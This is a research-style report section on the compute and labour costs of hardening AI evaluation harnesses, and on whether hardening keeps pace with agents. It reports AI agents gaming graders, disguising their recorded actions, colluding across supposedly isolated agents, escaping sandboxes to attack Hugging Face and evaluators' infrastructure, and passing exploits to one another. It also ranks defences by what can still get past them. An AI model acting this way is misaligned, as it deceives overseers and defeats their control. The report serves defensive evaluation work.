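Every review, re-run and isolated grader uses resources that could have gone into more research. A team choosing among them has four costs to count:

- the extra computing time that each attempt needs;
- the delay before the agent gets feedback;
- the honest results that the harness wrongly rejects;
- the labour of building and maintaining the harness.

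A defence can have little effect on one of these and a large effect on another. For example, blocking the web takes almost no computing time but can make some honest work impossible.

### Converting each cost into output

If a defence lengthens each attempt by a fraction *h*, the same machines finish 1/(1 + *h*) as many attempts per hour. Atinafu and Cohen's separate grader added 25–31% to the running time of working agents, which gives

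1/1.25 = 0.80 and 1/1.31 ≈ 0.76,

or 20–24% fewer attempts. Their tasks were small enough to run on one GPU. If the extra time is mostly a fixed amount per evaluation, it would matter much less in a training run that lasts for hours.

The overhead of review also depends on whether it is measured in tokens or money. When Vesper reviewed every program, the stronger model's runs used about 118,800 tokens per program, 33% more than the 89,600 used without review. But the reviewer's model cost $1.05 per million tokens and the main model $9.77. If the reviewer used all the extra tokens, it added about 3 cents to a program that cost 88 cents, or 3.5%. Ishibashi and colleagues compared runs with equal token budgets, which makes the overhead of review look about nine times as large as it was in money.

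Delay matters most to an agent that works on one attempt at a time. If it has 48 hours and each attempt takes one hour, it can learn from 48 scores. That falls to 24 if the harness re-runs every result on a second machine before returning the score. The harness could return a provisional score at once and finish the re-run in the background, but the agent might build on an exploit in the meantime.

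There is little evidence on how long such delays last in practice. With Vesper's stronger model and no database of past attempts, runs took 17.1 hours without review and 20.0 hours with it. With the weaker model, reviewed runs were faster, taking 4.9 hours compared with 9.3, so the times vary too much to isolate the effect of review.

Wrongful rejections reduce output even when the harness runs no slower. Zhong and colleagues' hardened Terminal-Bench graders accepted 65.2% of honest attempts, down from 76.1%. An agent then needs 1/0.652 ≈ 1.53 attempts per accepted result, up 17% from 1.31. The losses multiply, so if the same harness also added 25% to the running time, the output of honest work would fall to 0.80 × 0.86 ≈ 0.69 of the original. More attempts don't help if the grader rejects an entire method, as the hardened KernelBench grader did.

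Labour is harder to compare because much of it comes before the first scored attempt. Zhong and colleagues' main KernelBench experiments used an eight-GPU machine for about 48 hours, or 384 GPU-hours. They estimate that the model calls for all their experiments, including the final tests, cost about $5,000. Those 384 GPU-hours would add 38% to the computing bill for 1,000 one-hour attempts, but only 0.4% for 100,000. Sharing patches among tasks spreads the work further, although the tasks had to wait for the slowest one after each round.

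BenchJack's audit takes only about five calls to a coding agent once it has a copy of the benchmark. But each call can be a long session, and Wang and colleagues don't report how long a call takes or what it costs. They also give no estimate for redesigning the benchmarks that patches couldn't fix, which is probably the larger job.

Maintenance can require more people than are available. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this problem in the company's reinforcement learning environments, each of which includes tasks and a way to score them. A person had to judge every flagged environment, and by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Some reviewers also dismissed genuine flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer.

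### A worked budget

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts of one GPU-hour each, and the top 50 form a shortlist. If 30 of the attempts are exploits and all 30 make the shortlist, exploits are 3% of the attempts but 60% of the shortlist.

Re-running every attempt would take another 1,000 GPU-hours, doubling the compute used. Re-running only the shortlist would take 50 GPU-hours, adding 5%, and expose the same 30 exploits. That is 1.7 GPU-hours per exploit, compared with 33 for re-running everything. Re-running the shortlist therefore saves compute overall if following up a false result would waste more than 1.7 GPU-hours on average.

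This assumes that the re-run exposes every exploit, but some work on every run, so the shortlist also needs fresh test data and a code review. At half an hour per submission, one person could review the shortlist in 25 hours, while reviewing all 1,000 submissions would take 500 hours.

A fast check on every attempt can make the shortlist more useful. Suppose the check takes 36 seconds of GPU time per attempt and catches 24 of the 30 exploits. Over 1,000 attempts it adds 10 GPU-hours, and the new top 50 contains only six exploits.

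| Plan | GPU-hours | Honest results confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept all scores | 1,000 | 0 |
| Re-run the top 50 | 1,050 | 20 |
| Check every attempt quickly, then re-run the top 50 | 1,060 | 44 |
| Re-run every attempt | 2,000 | 970 |

Getting 44 confirmed results without the fast check would require 74 re-runs, so 10 GPU-hours of checking saves 24 GPU-hours of re-running.

Staged checking runs quick checks on every attempt and slower, more thorough ones on the few that someone will build on. The first stage can be very simple. According to *CompoundingKernel*, the kernel-writing model Kevin-32B gets no reward in training if its code uses PyTorch or contains no CUDA. Similarly, BenchJack can test an exploit on a sample of tasks when running the whole benchmark takes a lot of resources.

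The same approach saves compute on repeated runs. Re-running all 50 shortlisted attempts five times would add 250 GPU-hours, or 25%. Re-running each once, then repeating only the 20 honest ones four more times, would add 130 GPU-hours, or 13%.

The lightweight checks still need a low false-alarm rate because they run on every submission. In this budget, a 1% rate would reject about 10 of the 970 honest attempts, and nobody would normally review those again. Sending a submission with a doubtful flag to the next stage is safer than rejecting it outright.

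The low-compute stage of a staged evaluation also needs to check for signs of exploits, such as impossible scores or missing computation. OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolutionary search, evaluates programs in stages with score thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. This saves time on poor programs, but an exploit with a high score will pass both thresholds.

### When a final check comes too late

The budget above assumes that the attempts are independent, but in an evolutionary search they build on one another.

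An exploit can spread quickly in Ishibashi and colleagues' search. The search keeps five separate populations, called islands, with up to five programs each. It chooses 70% of parents from the top 20% of programs by score. On a full island, the top 20% is a single program, so an exploit in first place would be the parent of about 70% of that island's new programs. The search also copies the best programs to neighbouring islands every 50 programs.

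Suppose such an exploit appears after 200 of the 1,000 attempts and spreads quickly to every island. If its descendants keep the exploit, about 560 of the remaining 800 GPU-hours produce nothing useful, more than ten times the GPU-hours needed to re-run the shortlist. There may also be nothing worth keeping after the final check. In the worst run of Oved and colleagues' scheduling search, the 69 top-ranked programs were all the same exploit, so a shortlist of 50 would have contained no legitimate programs.

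The resource-intensive check therefore has to come before a program becomes a parent. Re-running only new leaders approximates this with few extra runs. At the scheduling search's rate of about six in 200, it would add roughly 3% to the worked budget. It would miss a program that uses an exploit and becomes a parent without ever taking the lead, so the harness should also check a sample of the other parents.

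Checking every program isn't always worthwhile. Review flagged none of the programs from Vesper's weaker model, and in runs without the database, the model's best score was slightly lower with review (2.627) than without review (2.636). Ishibashi and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller number of programs, but with two runs per setting, it could be chance.

Checks are harder to stage in reinforcement learning because every rewarded attempt can change the model. Removing an exploit from the results afterwards doesn't remove what the model learned from it. The check has to finish before the reward takes effect, which is why *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* puts its static check and judge inside the training process.

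If the check misses something, the team may have to discard training. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview and changed the environments after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept adding disclaimers to raise a score meant to reward honesty. Saving earlier versions of the model often limits the loss, but only if someone notices the problem soon enough.

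### The cost of leaving a harness weak

A weak harness uses up resources too, partly on work that people later have to withdraw or correct, as when Sakana revised its paper on the AI CUDA Engineer. A false result can also lead other teams to invest in the wrong method, as the inflated scores in Oved and colleagues' search could have done.

Exploits also waste the computing time used to produce them. *SOL-ExecBench* reports that its checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The largest group, 259 submissions, computed at lower precision than the task required, and another 134 altered timing functions. Some of the lower-precision submissions may be useful optimisations that broke the benchmark's rules, so not all of the 14.5% is necessarily wasted. A stronger harness wouldn't recover this time directly, but it would give the agent less reason to keep producing exploits.

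In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month. It flagged over 10% of them for problems that included exploits, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. The freeze did not cover training itself, so it does not count as a lost month of computing.

Later that year, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for pre-release models for several weeks. In a post on 31 August, it attributed the pause to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to the discovery of a scoring exploit. In three incidents disclosed on 30 July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured third-party environment gave them internet access. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, from its own tests, on 4 August.

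During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape a training environment. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or a better classifier. Anthropic has not said how much computing time it lost.

The pause is mainly evidence about how much poor containment reduces research throughput. Anthropic also suspects a link to scoring, because it believes flawed training environments contributed to the models' behaviour. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to exploits. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. This result supports the link but doesn't establish what caused the July incidents, and Anthropic says cheating in training is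 not the only cause of such behaviour.

OpenAI's halts were also about security. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, then kept a significant number of workloads for its Astra models paused until it could move them to more secure environments. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (Singh) reports that a second halt ended on 1 October, after an internal model had used a misconfiguration to get limited internet access. A team shouldn't count all the throughput lost to such halts when budgeting for better graders, but stronger isolation reduces the risk of both security breaches and score tampering.

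### Costs by measure

The table combines measurements from different systems, so its rows can't simply be added together.

| Measure | Measured or estimated cost | Main driver | No measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate grader | 2% more running time with a control agent and 25–31% with working agents (Atinafu and Cohen) | How often the agent triggers an evaluation | Long training runs |
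| Blocking test data during training | A few per cent more running time (Atinafu and Cohen) | Checks on file access | Stronger controls in the operating system |
| Judging results outside the test environment | About $10 and just under two hours per converted task (Houlamy and colleagues) | Number of tasks to convert | Extra grading time |
| Blocking the web | None available | Honest work that needs the web | Honest results lost |
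| Re-running results | One full attempt per repeat; 5% in the worked budget | Length of an attempt and size of the shortlist | Share of honest agent results that fail to recur |
| Replacing held-out data | 100,000 labelled items for ten rounds of 10,000 (estimate) | How quickly agents use up the data | How often a set needs replacing |
| Stricter kernel tests | Little extra time to compare outputs from existing repeat runs (Wafer) | Number of shapes and inputs | GPU time for a full set of tests |
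| Correctness proofs | About $73 per successful LARK proof with GLM 5.3 in PTX and CUDA | Complexity of the kernel and skill of the model | Kernels that the provers can't handle |
| Stronger test suites | About $2.50 and 18.5 minutes per task (Yu and colleagues), plus about $33 of human review (estimate) | Human review | Honest solutions lost on new tasks |
| Attack-and-repair loop | About $5,000 of model calls for all experiments, and 384 GPU-hours for KernelBench; 14% fewer honest passes on Terminal-Bench (Zhong and colleagues) | Rounds of attack and number of separate graders | Later maintenance |
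| BenchJack audit | About five agent calls (Wang and colleagues) | Size of the benchmark | Time, price and the labour of redesign |
| Reviewing every program in a search | For the same tokens, 23–25% fewer programs with the stronger model and 3–8% fewer with the weaker one (Ishibashi and colleagues); about 3.5% more money in one setting (estimate) | Number of programs and price of the reviewer | Delay, and honest programs rejected |
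| Rules learned from a judge | None available for KernelGuard (Baslak and colleagues) | New types of exploit | Computing time, upkeep and honest kernels rejected |
| Repairing training environments | A freeze on changes of roughly a month (Anthropic) | Number of flagged environments and available reviewers | Staff hours and lost research |

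## Judging whether hardening keeps pace with more capable agents

A team that has paid for these defences also needs to know how long they will last. That depends on how often agents try to exploit the harness and how often they could succeed, and published rates often mix the two. If a share *a* of runs contains an attempt and the grader's attack success rate is *s*, the chance that *n* independent runs produce at least one accepted exploit is

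1 − (1 − *as*)ⁿ.

Suppose agents try to cheat in 8% of runs (*a* = 0.08). Over 200 runs, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 15% if the grader accepts 1% of attempts (*s* = 0.01) and 80% if it accepts 10% (*s* = 0.10). Hardening mainly lowers *s*. Training agents not to cheat lowers *a*, but the people who build a harness rarely control training, and the next model may behave differently.

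### How often agents try

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations, where a model has to recover a hidden string from a simulated system. AISI counts any action outside the task's scope or against its rules as cheating, even if it fails. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported attempts by all five models tested. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These are lower bounds because a language model searched the runs for attempts and may have missed some.

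AISI found no clear link between capability and attempts, and thinks the way developers train their models matters a great deal. But five recent models from two developers are too few to rule out a link. GPT-5.4's figure comes from 475 runs, so chance alone could move it by about three percentage points either way. By contrast, in the experiment with impossible tasks that NIST cites, more capable models generally cheated more.

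*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, found much larger differences. It gave nine agents tasks that called for honest work, most of which contained a planted clue to a shortcut. In one task, the agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the clue doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read the file does.

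Average cheating rates over ten categories ran from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. More than half of Opus 5.5's average came from one category, mathematical research, where it cheated in 62% of episodes. GPT-6 Sol averaged 71.9% but never searched for the existing fix in the software-repair tasks. The agent software around the model also affects some models' rates. Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% with its developer's own agent software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative, while GPT-6 Astra's average hardly changed.

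Phan and colleagues also ran two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a matched set of tasks. The older models found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models did, and were less likely to cheat after finding one. An attempt rate therefore partly measures ability, because an agent can't take a shortcut it hasn't noticed. But newer models don't always cheat more. In creative writing, GPT-5 cheated in 95% of episodes and the newer Opus 5.5 in none.

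### What hardening does to the rate

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but had much less reinforcement learning, had an exploit rate of only 0.6%. This difference supports AISI's view that training matters as well as capability.

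All 13 models are old by now, but Thaman also compared an ordinary environment, modelled on common practice in public benchmarks, with hardened versions.

| Environment | Exploit rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 6.5% |
| Random names or markers in intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Less access to files | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, with strict parsing and protected files | 3.8% |
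| All four measures | 0.8% |

Each measure alone removed less than half of the exploits, but all of them together removed 88%. Agents completed about 83% of tasks with or without the hardening, so it doesn't seem to have blocked much honest work.

Thaman then made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same openings for exploits. All 13 models exploited the harder versions more often. The exploit rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and the rate for Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0% to 1.8%, although a rise that small in one model could be chance. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12, which made shortcuts relatively more attractive. A team that sets harder tasks as its agents improve may therefore see more exploits even if the harness has no new flaws.

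### Why the rates can't be compared

The measured rate of reward hacking for o3 depends heavily on the test. METR found it in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, while Thaman found a rate of 11.8% on standard tasks. The three recent studies differ in nearly every part of the measurement.

| Study | Openings for exploits | What counts | Share of what | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Whatever the cybersecurity tasks and their surroundings offer | Any action outside the rules | Runs | A language model |
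| Phan and colleagues | Mostly planted | Trying to use the shortcut, or, in one category, shifting an estimate towards the user's view | An equal-weighted average of ten categories | A language model or classifier, depending on the task |
| Thaman | Weaknesses typical of public benchmarks | Logged events such as reading the grader's private files | Task steps, or chains of steps | Fixed rules |

Reported cheating rates can differ widely even on the same benchmark. Kouremetis and colleagues list three rates for Cybench, the set of security puzzles. CAISI found cheating in about 0.3% of all logs, a second study found it in 3.4% of successful runs, and their own tests without an instruction against cheating found it in 37.1% of successful runs. The last two figures are both shares of successful runs but still differ elevenfold, presumably because the models, prompts and detection methods differed.

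None of these rates shows whether one harness is safer than another. To compare two harnesses, a team has to run the same agents with the same instructions on both, as Thaman did.

### When exploits decide the result

Attempts to cheat matter most when they succeed on tasks the agent might not have solved honestly. In June, for example, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

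| Treatment of cheated attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheated attempts as failures could understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR had to rely partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, whose model it was evaluating, to judge the model's ability.

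Some of the exploits reached material that METR had hidden. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. Holding tests back therefore protects them only if the submitted code cannot report information it accesses while the grader runs it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity evaluation went beyond the grader and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards.

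Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' actions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have wanted to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so they could fool it, more than to steal answers.

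OpenAI had accidentally given many of these agents impossible tasks. The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached an answer, and they spent much of their effort trying to get around this nonexistent check. Some learned to disguise their recorded actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such changes, all on a small scale.

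The investigation focused on a single week. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

The incident shows that even when a harness keeps its grader separate, agents can look for information about the scorer in services they share, in the developer's own network or at an outside company. The harness also has to isolate agents from one another, because sharing results makes them much better at finding flaws. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that helped the rest, which would have made no sense for an agent working alone. The formula at the start of this section assumes independent runs, so it would understate the risk from agents that share results.

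OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out a plan that includes stronger network protections, confined execution, regular automated security tests and more monitoring. It also claims that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

AISI had two incidents of its own. In one, a model taking an evaluation that a configuration mistake had made impossible tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by running code on an outside service. The attempt set off an alert and failed, but AISI thinks it could have worked against less secure infrastructure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the other, in which agents with open internet access and some safety filters switched off took sustained action against real people and organisations.

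Two of these three incidents involved impossible tasks. Checking that every task has a solution before agents see it would remove one trigger for such behaviour, although agents in CheatBench also cheated on tasks that appeared possible.

### Exploits that spread between agents

An agent can pick up an exploit from another agent's code instead of discovering it itself. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on programming problems with a weak grader until the models learned to exploit it. They then gave other models some of the resulting submissions, all from different problems, as examples of a teammate's work.

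With ten examples from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 used an exploit in 84.9% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in only 0.4%. But when GPT-5.5 failed and received the grader's error messages, it then used an exploit in about a quarter of those cases. Testing only first submissions would have made GPT-5.5 seem almost immune.

Hu and colleagues also passed submissions along chains of agents, where each agent saw only work from the one before. On hard tasks, exploits persisted in several chains after the original source had left. They derive a condition for this. If a small share *x* of the passing submissions contain an exploit, the share at the next step is roughly *Rx*, with

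*R* = *k*θ/*u*,

where *k* is the number of examples an agent sees, θ the chance that it passes by copying an exploit when exactly one example contains one, and *u* its chance of passing when none does. With five examples, θ at 10% and *u* at 80%, *R* is about 0.63 and the exploit dies out. If harder tasks lower *u* to 40% and θ stays the same, *R* is 1.25 and the exploit spreads.

A stricter grader can stop agents from passing on exploits, because they pass on only submissions that the grader accepts. The team's strict grader loads the solution in a separate process, calls its function directly and compares the outputs as plain text. This blocked the three exploits they studied, but the grader still accepted some solutions with hardcoded answers to the test cases.

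Reviewing agents also stopped most of the exploits, but they rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more exploits when they knew that the weak grader had passed the submission. CAISI's advice to tell reviewers whether an attempt succeeded therefore probably holds only when the grader's verdict is reliable.

### Which side gains as agents improve

Defenders can build up fixes, because a fix that removes a flaw works against every later agent that would have used it. KernelBench's shared patches and KernelGuard's rules carry such fixes over to new tasks and submissions. Defenders can also read their own source code, which let a weaker model harden a grader against stronger models that couldn't see the code. Some checks don't weaken as agents improve, since no agent can make a chip exceed its peak speed or get a sound proof checker to accept a false theorem.

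But attackers need only one flaw. Suppose a harness has ten flaws and a run has the same small chance of finding each. Fixing nine cuts the exploit rate tenfold, but the rate returns to where it started once agents are ten times as likely to find the last one. Better agents can also do things earlier ones couldn't, so a shared service that was harmless last year may become a way into the harness. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's researchers, warns in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that smarter models may find unexpected ways around restrictions. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns unless evaluations keep changing along with the models. AISI adds that the harm can grow even if agents don't attempt exploits more often, because more capable models may choose exploits that do more damage and are harder to detect.

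So far, removing a whole class of flaw, as SplitBench did, has worked better than patching individual exploits, and BenchJack got past patches of that kind on Terminal-Bench. However, the test of SplitBench excluded the kind of attack on infrastructure that OpenAI's agents carried out.

In some tasks, such as secure file deletion in Terminal-Bench, a defender has nothing to check. In the photograph task, copied coordinates can be identical to ones the agent worked out, so the harness needs a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter.

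The agent's own account is a poor substitute for a reliable record. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cheating cases. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened them with its next command. If no reliable record is possible, the team should redesign the task so that honest work produces a result the team can check, or drop the task.

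### Ranking the defences

The table orders the defences from least to most dependent on the agent failing to find a flaw. The order is a judgement, and neighbouring rows could reasonably swap places.

| Rank | Defence | What it depends on | What can still get past it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Hardware limits and mathematical bounds on scores | Physics or arithmetic | False results within the limit |
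| 2 | Machine-checked proofs | A sound checker, translation and specification | Anything the proof leaves out, such as speed |
| 3 | Limits on what repeated scoring reveals | Statistical bounds that hold for any strategy | Hidden data that leaks by another route |
| 4 | Random test inputs drawn after submission | Inputs that don't exist while the agent works | Work fitted to general features of the inputs |
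| 5 | Re-running with new seeds | Statistics | Exploits that work on every run |
| 6 | Removing the answers | Finding every copy | Answers in the model's training data |
| 7 | Separate graders and isolated agents | No usable flaw in containers, networks or shared services | Attacks on the infrastructure |
| 8 | Stronger test suites | The agent not finding behaviour that the tests miss | Wrong code that passes |
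| 9 | Patches and rules for known exploits | The agent not finding a new variant | New exploits |
| 10 | Judge models and transcript review | The reviewer noticing what the agent did | Disguised code or altered records |
| 11 | Instructions not to cheat | The agent's compliance | Any agent that ignores them |

The table ranks defences by how long they should last, not by how many exploits they catch. Thaman's hardening measures mostly belong in the lower half, yet they removed most of the exploits the models of the time attempted.

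Judge models are the hardest to rank, because a defender can replace the judge whenever a better model comes out. They rank low here because an improving agent can also write more convincing code. In the longer chains that Hu and colleagues studied, Gemini 3.1 Pro's exploits came with increasingly persuasive justifications that nobody had asked for.

Isolation needs more upkeep than its middle rank suggests, because all the defences ranked above it run as programs. An agent that gets past isolation could defeat them by changing the program that compares its time with the hardware limit, reading new test inputs as the harness generates them, or changing a proof checker's settings. A team should try to break its isolation again whenever it adds a service that agents share, and should test isolation and every defence ranked below it whenever it starts scoring a more capable model.
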